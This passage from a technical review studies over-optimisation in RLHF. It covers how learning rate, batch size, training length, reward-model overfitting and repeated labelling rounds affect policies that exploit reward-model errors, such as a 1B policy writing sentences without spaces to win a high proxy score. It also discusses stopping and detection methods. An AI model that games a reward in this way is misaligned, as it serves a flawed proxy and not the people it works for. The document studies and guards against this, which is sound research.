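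Another control changed only the sign of the entropy term, so that it rewarded probable responses. With the 1B policy at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable at coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 gave a win rate close to that of the KL-penalised run. The failed runs had used the same optimiser and learning rate, so 10⁻⁶ was not in itself too high for this policy. With the 2.8B policy, however, no coefficient gave a stable improvement at either low rate.

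Çağatan and Akgün call all these failures over-optimisation, but some may have been closer to training collapse, because growing jumps between consecutive policies are a sign of unstable updates. The KL-penalised runs all used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the study does not show how high the rate could go with a penalty. Each configuration ran only once. The 2.8B policy was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one, which could be partly chance, as the paper acknowledges, although it failed at all six KL coefficients.

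A similar pattern appeared with SimPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without a reward model or a reference policy. With a 1B Pythia model, every SimPO run at 10⁻⁶ over-optimised, whereas 2 × 10⁻⁷ worked much better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a reference policy, is known to work at 10⁻⁶. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a low learning rate can anchor the policy when there is no reference policy. They also point out that one published SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than the corresponding DPO configuration, so a low learning rate cannot fully explain SimPO's success.

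### Different outcomes at one learning rate

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, deliberately avoided a learning-rate sweep. They trained Pythia policies of the same three sizes on the same summarisation task, with four random seeds, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout. The larger policies did well, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time.

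Two of the 1B runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. Their penalised reward was higher than in the other runs, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies learned to write whole sentences without spaces between the words. At 85 nats the KL penalty deducts 4.25 points, so the reward model must have given this text a very high score. By the definitions used here, the two policies had over-optimised rather than collapsed, because their training objective had improved.

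Runs that differ only in their random seed can end far apart on the gold-reward curve. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives at best an expected distance, and one run at each rate is not enough to reliably separate the effect of the rate from chance. This weakens Çağatan and Akgün's comparison between model sizes more than their comparison between learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, because the difference between those rates recurred across many coefficients.

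The reward model is a more likely cause than the learning rate. Huang and colleagues found that their 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. Hugging Face later trained a 1B policy at the same learning rate, using a starting model and reward model from Huang and colleagues' study. GPT-4o mini preferred its summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the starting model. A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ can therefore work well at this size, even with a reward model from the weak 1B group.

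*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a new algorithm on TL;DR and a dialogue dataset, sweeping learning rates above and below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, then the default in Hugging Face's library. The results were noisy, but after smoothing, some rates did consistently better than others, and the default was a good choice in every case. The new algorithm appeared, if anything, less sensitive to the learning rate than PPO.

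The sweep measures the penalised proxy reward on held-out prompts. The two 1B policies that GPT-3.5 judged so badly would have been among the best by that measure. A sweep of this kind can identify rates that are too low for the policy to learn or high enough to cause a collapse, but it may favour a rate that over-optimises. The good rate found in this sweep is also fourteen times the one at which Çağatan and Akgün's entropy runs failed. A learning rate from another project is of little use without the penalty, batch size and run length used with it.

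### Collapse from large updates

Training can become unstable once the learning rate passes a threshold. A simple example is plain gradient descent on one weight that differs from its best value by x, with loss ½cx² and learning rate η. The gradient is cx, so each update replaces x with (1 − ηc)x. If ηc = 1.9, the weight overshoots on every update but still converges, because its error shrinks by a tenth each time. Raising the learning rate by about 10%, so that ηc = 2.1, makes the error grow by a tenth per update, and after 50 updates it is 117 times as large.

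A language model has billions of weights, and as the learning rate rises, the direction in which the loss curves most sharply reaches its stability threshold first. Adam's rescaling moves the threshold and limits how fast the error can grow. In PPO, however, the damage can compound, because the damaged policy generates the next batch of responses and the value model has had little training on such text.

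This is a plausible account of the collapses in Hugging Face's detoxification study, which used a different learning rate for each model. The 6B model also had a problem unrelated to PPO. To save memory, Hugging Face stored its weights in bfloat16, a number format with only about two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 can then change only in steps of about 0.00012, and an update smaller than half a step rounds to zero. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Adam would leave such a weight unchanged and update only much smaller ones. A rate high enough to change most of the weights might be too high for the rest, so the model's fragility may have come partly from the number format rather than its size.

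Other studies do not suggest that larger policies generally need lower learning rates. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every policy size, and their bad runs occurred with the smallest policies. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, the middle size was the least stable.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, varied the learning rate in a setting with no learned reward to exploit. A 1.5B Qwen2.5 model was trained on an arithmetic game of reaching a target number, where a program could check the answer. PPO reached higher accuracy sooner with a learning rate above 10⁻⁶ than with 10⁻⁶ itself, but its accuracy fluctuated more. The policy also lost entropy faster, so it settled earlier on a narrow range of responses.

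These results concern only stability. A correct sum stays correct however hard the policy optimises for it, so the higher final accuracy does not show that a high learning rate would be safe with a preference model or a toxicity classifier. With such a reward model, the faster run would also reach the model's errors sooner, and a policy that had already lost most of its variety would sample fewer alternatives to the outputs that exploit those errors.

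### Batch size and repeated passes

Developers often compare learning rates without comparing how many times each run applies them. Under PPO, the number of weight updates is the number of sampled batches, times the mini-batches in each, times the passes over it. The main settings from two of the summarisation studies illustrate the difference:

| | Huang and colleagues | Çağatan and Akgün, KL penalty |
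|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Responses sampled | 1,000,000 | about 117,000 |
| Responses per weight update | 512 | 16 |
| Updates per sampled batch | 4 | 16 |
| Total weight updates | about 7,800 | about 29,000 |
| Sum of the learning rates over the run | 0.012 | 0.015 |

The second column assumes one response per prompt, but RLOO needs at least two, so the true totals may be higher. Both runs lower the learning rate linearly, which halves its sum over the training steps. The second run's sum is slightly larger, even though that run has a third of the learning rate and about an eighth of the responses.

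The runs are still less alike than the sum suggests. An average over 16 responses is much noisier than one over 512, so more of the small updates cancel out, and clipping discards part of what the later passes would have added. Halving the number of passes from four to two therefore has a smaller effect than halving the learning rate, although both halve the sum.

When updates are noisy, the policy also gains less from moving away from the reference policy. Lian tested this with GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no value model and compares each response with others to the same question. Groups of two gave noisier updates than groups of four or eight, and the policy ended with a higher KL divergence from the reference policy and lower accuracy. Going from four to eight helped only slightly. Hugging Face likewise reports better test results with larger mini-batches and proposed them as a way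 to improve its 6B model. A developer whose policy drifts far for little gain can therefore try a larger batch before concluding that the reward model is at fault.

### Quality at the same KL divergence

If two runs at different learning rates reach the same KL divergence, the faster one could still have worse text. Let each update consist of a consistent part and a random part. With constants a and b for their sizes,

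KL ≈ (aηT)² + b²η²T.

The first term is the square of the consistent distance, D = aηT. The second term, the random part, equals (b²/a) × η × D, so for a given D it is proportional to the learning rate η.

In the worked example, suppose that each update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ also adds a random movement of 0.1, ten times the consistent movement. When the consistent distance reaches its best value of 4.48, the random movement has added 4.5 nats, for a total of 24.6. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the random movement adds 13.4 nats by the same consistent distance, for a total of 33.5. If the faster run stops at 24.6 nats instead, its consistent distance is only 3.7.

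How much gold reward the faster run loses depends on how the random movement affects the text. If it affects neither reward, the faster run's gold reward at 24.6 nats is 1.76 instead of 1.79, a trivial loss that a little more training would recover. If it makes sentences less coherent, the faster run has a lower peak gold reward, and no stopping point would make up the difference.

Experiments give some support to both possibilities. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. If the learning rate behaved the same way, a high rate would only make gold reward peak sooner. But they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the other settings. They also noticed that PPO's own limit on the change between consecutive policies, which slows the growth of KL divergence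 from the starting point, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why. This difference suggests that the path a policy takes may matter as well as the distance it moves.

Differences in training method can change the reward at a given KL divergence. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares standard RLHF with a method that spreads the reward model's score over the tokens of a response. The second method obtained more proxy reward at almost every KL divergence. The standard run moved too far from the reference policy and then came back, so its plot of reward against KL divergence is hook-shaped. A high learning rate could plausibly cause the same overshoot, but the experiment did not vary the rate, and a higher proxy reward does not show that the text was better. Lambert lists a change of optimiser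 among the possible remedies for over-optimisation, a suggestion that also depends on the policy's path during training affecting the result.

None of these studies plots gold reward against KL divergence for several learning rates. Çağatan and Akgün come closest, because they report both KL divergence and win rates. In their entropy runs, the 2.8B policy was severely over-optimised at KL divergences that the 1B and 6.9B policies tolerated, but that comparison is across model sizes, not learning rates.

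The missing experiment would train one policy against one reward model at three or four learning rates, with several seeds for each, and continue every run well past its peak gold reward. The batch size, number of passes and shape of the schedule would stay the same, and a gold model or human judges would score frequent snapshots. If the curves of gold reward against KL divergence coincided, developers could use a high rate to save computing time and stop sooner. If the curves separated, plotting gold reward against proxy reward would help explain the gap. If the curves coincided on this second plot, that would suggest that some of the KL divergence in the high-rate runs came from policy changes that affected neither reward. If the high-rate runs still had less gold reward for the same proxy reward, the large updates would have damaged something the reward model did not measure.

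## Experiments on training length and stopping

The number of updates is a poor guide to how far a run has moved along the gold-reward curve. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs had the same settings and number of updates but ended about 35 nats apart. The number of updates in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. In batches of 128, one pass over 92,000 preference pairs takes 719 updates, and one pass over half as many takes 360.

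KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but it is an average over prompts. A policy that has moved 1 nat on 99 prompts and 400 nats on one averages about 5 nats. KL divergence is also a sum over tokens, so a drift of 0.2 nats per token comes to 10 nats for a 50-token response and 20 nats for a 100-token one. Developers therefore also need several other measurements.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
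|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference policy | How far the policy has moved | Whether the text improved |
| Proxy reward on held-out prompts | Underfitting, or overfitting to the training prompts | Errors in the reward model |
| Score from an independent judge | Worse text despite a higher proxy reward | Errors that the judge shares with the reward model |
| Average response length | Padding, or answers that have become too short | Bad answers of normal length |
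| Diversity within and across responses | Loops, or one answer for every prompt | Varied but poor text |

### Decline within a single epoch

Some of the clearest evidence on training length comes from direct alignment methods, which learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, which gives the reward as λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. In the Bradley–Terry loss, that term cancels:

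loss = −log σ(m), where m = λ [log(π(y_chosen)/π_ref(y_chosen)) − log(π(y_rejected)/π_ref(y_rejected))].

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with two other methods that use the same margin m. SLiC has the loss max(0, 1 − m), which gives no incentive to raise the margin above 1. IPO has the loss (m − 1)², which also penalises a margin above 1. The researchers trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of λ, each for one pass over about 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries for 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

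With all three methods, win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. When λ was small, most of the 6.9B policies did best after about a quarter of the epoch (about 180 updates), then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 150 updates. If it stayed constant afterwards, these policies peaked when the learning rate summed over updates had reached about a sixth of its total for the run.

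The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the paper scored only a few snapshots of each run. With 256 prompts, a win rate also has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. But the smaller policies also tended to decline after the first quarter of training, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The 1B policies reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones at the same λ and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B policy trained with IPO hardly declined at all. Lambert suggests that direct alignment makes it easier to work at a fixed KL distance. But in these runs, the KL distance at a given λ depended on the method and the size of the policy, so a developer would still have to measure it.

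Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, d(α − β log d), to these results, using GPT-4's win rates in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d, which has the same general shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the view that win rates rise and then fall with distance, but they don't establish which formula is right.

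The training loss did not show where the peak was. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response was closely related to win rate. For IPO, higher accuracy went with higher win rates only because larger models did better on both. Response length was a partial warning sign, since log-probability ratios depended on length much more in the 1B policies than in the larger ones. However, adding a length penalty to DPO did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

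Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, ran DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. They also found that the snapshot with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best policy. Win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, whereas many of Rafailov and colleagues' policies peaked within the first epoch. The two studies used different models, data and prompts, so neither result gives a safe number of epochs for another project.

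### Why quality can fall before any example repeats

During the first pass over a dataset, the policy has not yet trained on the pairs in the next batch, so the loss on that batch measures how well it does on new data. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain a decline that starts a quarter of the way through. Rafailov and colleagues instead suggest that the decline occurs because the loss constrains the policy so little.

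Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 10% each, and other responses share the remaining 80%. One trained policy raises the chosen response to 50% and leaves the rejected one at 10%. Another lowers the chosen response to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss is the same for both policies because each makes the chosen response five times as probable as the rejected one. But the first policy gives 40% of its probability to responses outside the pair and the second gives them 94%, even though the labels contain no information about the quality of those responses.

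Contradictory labels make the problem worse. If one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss is lowest when training has changed both probabilities by the same factor. A policy that produces A half the time and B half the time then has the same loss as one that almost always produces an unlabelled response C. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under conditions that conflicting preferences can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data. New pairs rule out some of these policies, but a dataset can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

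To see where the probability goes, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to choose a path through a tree with three options at each step. The network learned from three demonstrations and then from a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the training data. DPO's results varied between repeats, as one would expect if many solutions have the same loss. Because the network saw the same pair repeatedly, the experiment shows that probability can move outside the training data, but not how quickly this happens during a first pass over 92,000 pairs.

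A falling probability for the chosen responses isn't a reliable sign of over-optimisation either. Developers often fine-tune the starting model, π_ref, on those same responses, so its own outputs resemble them. On such text the average of log(π/π_ref) is roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which falls as the trained policy π moves away from π_ref, whether its responses get better or worse. In these experiments, win rates first improved as this average fell, and only later declined.

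### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

During a long project, developers can have people label the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on those labels. Wolf and colleagues simulated four such rounds with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences. At the start of each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

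They first varied the preference data, training the reward model on the latest round's pairs only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or every pair so far. All three options prevented the collapse in gold reward that followed the first round's peak. Using every pair worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but part of its advantage may come from having more data, since by the fourth round that reward model had four times as many pairs as in the first. The option that used only the latest pairs had the same number in both rounds and still did much better in the fourth, so it mattered which policy had written the responses.

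The second choice was which reward to optimise. Wolf and colleagues tried the latest reward model alone, the average score of all the models so far, their lowest score, and a single model made by averaging their weights. With 70M reward models, averaging the scores or the weights gave little or no improvement over the latest model alone. With 160M models, the average or lowest score improved results a lot, and by the fourth round they were close to those from training on all the data.

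Where the policy restarted each round had the most serious consequences. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model every round was the most reliable option. The final policy then trained for only 6,000 of the project's 24,000 steps, and earlier rounds affected it only through their preference data. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst option. These policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model with the same sampling of pairs improved every round, so the data did not cause the failure.

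A better reward model may not fix an over-optimised policy, because the policy now rarely produces different responses. Wolf and colleagues found that entropy had fallen during the long optimisation. If a policy gives one bad response with a probability of 99.9%, a batch of 256 responses to the same prompt has only a 23% chance of containing a different one. In the other batches, every response gets the same score, so PPO has nothing better to reinforce. Preference pairs for the next round are also less useful when both responses are nearly identical.

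As a compromise, each round started from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. These policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still didn't recover. The KL penalty measured drift from the new starting point, so it could not return an over-optimised policy to the original model.

Even with the best options, gains became small after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. The average proxy and gold rewards moved closer, but the difference between their full distributions grew again at high KL divergences in every round. A reward model can therefore look safer on average than it is for the highest-scoring responses.

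### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues had earlier used their PPO formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If k rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round over the same distance. Fresh labels therefore reduce only the loss described by β, not the effect of noise on the initial slope α.

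With the invented values from the learning-rate example, α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round gains at most 1.79, at d = 4.48. Four rounds over the same total distance would gain 4.28. If each of the four rounds instead ran to its own peak, the total distance and the gain would both be four times those of the single round, and the gain would be 7.17.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues also say that the prediction can hold only up to some number of rounds. For a fixed d, βd log k grows without limit as k increases, because the formula has an infinite slope at d = 0. The less accurate version with log(1 + d) caps the total at αd for any number of rounds.

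Wolf and colleagues' results do not test the formula directly. Their most reliable method restarted from the original model in each round, so the distances did not accumulate. Retraining on more data should also have reduced β. The runs that continued from the previous round's policy are closer to the formula's assumptions, but each round still ran for the full 6,000 steps instead of covering a share of a fixed total distance. The formula predicts a loss from any round that goes more than 2.72 times as far as its peak, and repeating such a round would add another loss. A proper test would shorten each round as the number of rounds increased.

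### Choosing when to stop

The safest approach is to train somewhat past the likely peak and then choose an earlier version. The theoretical stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an estimate of how far the proxy and true rewards disagree, and a KL penalty, which can act much like early stopping, still needs a judge to choose λ. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save snapshots of the policy from early in the run, spaced by KL divergence. If each snapshot is 1.5 times as far from the reference policy as the last (2.25 times the KL divergence), the PPO formula implies that the best one has at least 98% of the maximum gain. Eight snapshots cover distances from 1 to 17, or roughly 1 to 290 nats.
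2. Have every snapshot answer the same held-out prompts, and score the answers with a judge that played no part in training. Record the other measurements in the table too.
3. Continue until the judge's score has clearly fallen, then choose the snapshot with the highest score. If two are too close to separate, take the earlier one, because under the PPO formula stopping at half the best distance costs less than going twice as far.
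4. Score the chosen snapshot again on new prompts, preferably with a second judge.
5. Ask people to compare its answers with those of the starting model and at least one earlier snapshot, without telling them which is which.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of the third step on simulated RLHF runs. Its rule stops a run after an outside evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best snapshot. About 60% of the runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99% of the declining runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were declining. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the declining runs, because the loss levelled off at a similar point in declining and improving runs.

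Stopping every run at 65% of its planned length caught all the bad runs but also cut short all the good ones. The paper gives this rule a false-alarm rate of 64.5% rather than 100%, so the rate must also count other kinds of job that the rule never stops. If only improving RLHF runs are counted, the two-fall rule's false-alarm rate works out at about 2.3%, not the published 1.5%.

Zhang and colleagues generated all these curves from formulas and have not tried the rule on records of real training. The results also depended on how often they evaluated. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, but evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because few runs could show two falls before they ended.

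*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* provides some evidence from real training. It used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop PPO on Llama 2 7B. This substantially improved the policy's win rate with a standard reward model, and gave better results than training with a KL penalty. GPT-4 both judged the win rates and identified hacked responses, so the comparison still needs an independent check.

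*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs less compute and scores snapshots from the training logs. The paper covers reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, where the logged reward is close to the real goal. With a learned reward model, the log would record the faulty proxy reward, so the method could favour an over-optimised policy.

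### Errors in the judge

Noise in the judge's scores makes both stopping and selection less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the noise to 0.12, on curves that fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after their peak, the share of declining runs that the rule caught dropped to 70%. If quality has levelled off and the scores vary only through independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of falling in order. Over ten evaluations, the rule would stop such a run 77% of the time. Stopping does little harm on a true plateau, but the same noise can also hide a slow improvement.

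Choosing the snapshot with the highest win rate exaggerates the gain. If 20 snapshots are equally good and each win rate has an independent standard error of 3.1 points (the figure for 256 prompts), the highest-scoring one will appear nearly 6 points better than it is. Scoring the chosen snapshot on new prompts removes this exaggeration, because the luck in its first score doesn't carry over.

New prompts don't remove errors that the judge shares with the reward model. A second reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data, as in the Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, can detect errors that come from the particular pairs the first model was trained on. But if the labellers favoured confident, wordy answers throughout, both models will learn to favour them, and the judge's score can keep rising even when readers would prefer an earlier snapshot. A judge from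 a different model family, trained on different labels, is less likely to have the same bias.

Choosing a snapshot by its judge score also optimises against the judge. The effect is small when picking one of eight snapshots. But a team that compares 50 snapshots from each of 40 runs is picking from 2,000 policies, and some may score well because they happen to exploit a weakness in the judge. If the team then changes its settings to suit that judge and repeats the search, the judge becomes another proxy reward. The team can limit this problem by keeping a second judge and a set of prompts unused until the final choice, but both become less independent each time they are reused for selection.

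Human ratings are the last check, and they require more than a few dozen comparisons. If people really prefer the chosen snapshot to an earlier one 60% of the time, a test needs about 190 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a 55% preference, it needs about 780. Most teams can collect that many ratings for two or three snapshots but not for every one, so the automatic judge's scores still determine which snapshots people rate. Including an earlier snapshot matters because the chosen one could beat the starting model easily even if the policy had been better earlier in training.

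## How the reward model's own training limits the policy

The reward model has its own learning rate and training length, and in the simplest pipeline developers fix both before the policy's reinforcement learning begins. If they train the reward model for too long, it can overfit its preference data, so that its predictions keep improving on the pairs it has seen but get worse on new pairs of the same kind. The policy then optimises against these errors for its whole run.

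### How one comparison can produce an extreme score

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have a true reward of 0. Labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer A to either alternative 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B, but only one of A with C.

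The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between A and B. In the single comparison with C, there is a 27% chance that the labeller picks C. If the labeller does, raising C's score always reduces the loss on that pair, so the loss is minimised only at an infinite gap. A policy that fully optimised the resulting reward would always choose C.

A reward model that scores C 4 points above A predicts new labels poorly. Its expected loss on a new comparison of A and C is 2.9, compared with 0.58 for the correct scores.

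Under a KL penalty, small errors in the reward model's scores do limited damage, but large ones can dominate the policy. At λ = 0.5, a score that is half a point too high multiplies a response's probability relative to other responses by 2.7, and a score that is 4 points too high multiplies it by about 3,000. Policies rarely reproduce a response from the preference data word for word, but a memorised label can also raise the scores of similar text, because the reward model uses the same weights for every response.

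More labels would correct this kind of error, but not the one in the earlier example of answer length, where the reward model could represent only a straight line. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses "overfitting" more broadly, to include reliance on irrelevant features such as length. Held-out pairs can expose memorised labels, but they may not expose a length bias if their labellers also favoured long answers.

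### Why developers usually train for one epoch

A reward model's loss on held-out pairs often starts to rise after the first epoch. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that validation loss and accuracy were both best after one epoch on two preference datasets, with accuracy of 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community. Accuracy was slightly lower after three epochs, and longer runs had much worse validation scores.

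The reward model's training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which suggests that it had begun to memorise the training pairs.

Validation loss can rise a lot with little change in accuracy. Suppose a reward model picks the preferred response in 70% of new pairs. If it always gives its pick a probability of 70%, its loss is 0.61. If it instead scores its pick 4 points higher every time, its loss is 1.22, with the same accuracy. This overconfidence multiplies every score gap by 4.7, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing λ by 4.7. A developer could undo it by raising λ, but no value of λ corrects a reward model that ranks a bad response above a good one because it memorised a wrong label.

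Cohere, an AI company, reports a more severe failure in its technical report *Command A* (2025). Its reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second epoch. Cohere therefore trained them in two stages. The first made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples, with a batch size of 1,024 and a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The second used a batch size of 16 and a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. This rate is 13 times lower, but each update averages over 64 times fewer examples, so a single example may influence the weights more than in the first stage.

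There is little direct evidence on how the reward model's learning rate affects the policy. Aouad and colleagues found that reward-model training worked at rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. They compared 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁵ in pilot runs on 75,000 comparisons, and the higher rate always gave a lower validation loss. Each pilot had only 125 updates, so the models trained at the lower rate may simply have underfitted. They did not test whether the learning rate affected how robust the reward model was to optimisation by the policy.

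### Softening the labels between epochs

Zhu and colleagues tested how later epochs affect neural reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They took prompts and responses from a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used a 6B gold reward model to label the pairs. To imitate inconsistent labellers, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs.

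They then used PPO to train a 125M policy against each reward model's checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. Gold reward still began to fall within a few thousand steps. Early stopping of the reward model therefore did not prevent over-optimisation, even though it avoided the later epochs, when memorisation was worst.

Their analysis gives one reason why stopping early helps. If all scores start out equal, a single step of gradient descent over the whole dataset changes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example with three responses, suppose A beats B 731 times out of 1,000 and loses once to C. The net wins are 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C. The step correctly ranks A first, and C's single lucky win barely raises its score. But C scores far above B, although the two are equally good, so the scores are inaccurate. The result covers only one step,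 whereas an epoch of neural-network training usually has hundreds or thousands.

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, lets training continue by changing the labels after each epoch:

new label = (1 − w) × old label + w × the model's predicted probability,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the original label is 1, meaning that the first response won, and after one epoch the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.6. With w = 0.7, the new label is 0.72. The loss on this pair is now lowest at a score gap of 0.94, instead of at an infinite gap.

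With a suitable w, the model learns frequently compared pairs before their labels have changed much. It learns rare pairs slowly, so its predictions for them stay near 0.5 and move their labels toward 0.5 too. In the neural-network experiments, the reward model's test loss kept falling over several epochs, and the policy's gold reward kept rising during PPO.

The method still requires choosing a training length. In the simplified theory, scores and labels stop changing only when every response has the same score and every label is 0.5, so endless training would not preserve what the model had learned. The guarantee of accurate scores applies only while w times the number of epochs is well below 1. The neural-network experiments used w = 0.7, so the guarantee doesn't cover them even in the first epoch. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best snapshot at the end of each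 epoch, which may explain part of the steady fall in loss.

### More epochs or more pairs

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, regardless of model size. To check whether these models had simply had too few updates, they compared four epochs over 2,000 pairs with one epoch over 8,000, which gives the same number of updates. Training on new pairs worked much better than repeating old ones.

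| Distinct pairs | Epochs | Validation loss | Improvement over chance (0.693) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The three extra epochs did not change the gold reward after optimisation, whereas quadrupling the data raised it substantially. The extra epochs did not increase validation loss either, so this experiment does not reproduce the collapse that Cohere describes. It used only small datasets, near the size at which the models started to learn anything useful.

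The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons was about the same for large and small reward models. Gao and colleagues say this similarity contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to this experiment. Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. The results also provide weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to best-of-n optimisation, even if one reached that loss with more parameters and the other with more data.

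With human labels, too, each further gain in reward model accuracy takes more data than the last. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that doubling the preference data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, a 10-point increase would take about 550 times as much data. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points.

### How much improvement a preference dataset allows

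Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on the gain in gold reward that applies however the developer uses the preference data. Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Labellers compare pairs that the developer chose without knowing either the rewards or the prompt that the policy will face. The policy then sees the labels and the prompt, and picks a suitable response. The limit is

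Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

- Δ is the expected gain in gold reward over a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses.
- K is the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows, in nats.
- M is the number of comparisons in the preference data.
- p also stands for how well data from one prompt carries over to another, because a higher p means that prompts share more of their suitable answers.

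The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the limit, so allowing more divergence cannot raise it when data is scarce, and adding data cannot raise it when little divergence is allowed.

If only the KL divergence K is known, the gain Δ in mean gold reward is at most σ√(2K), the bound described earlier. The proof uses the fact that, for any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Let f be t times the difference between a response's gold reward and the mean under the reference policy, with t > 0. For normally distributed rewards, the logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

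The proof for M uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an expected gain of zero. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, where Z is the amount by which the highest gold reward among the suitable labelled responses exceeds the mean, or zero if none exceeds it.

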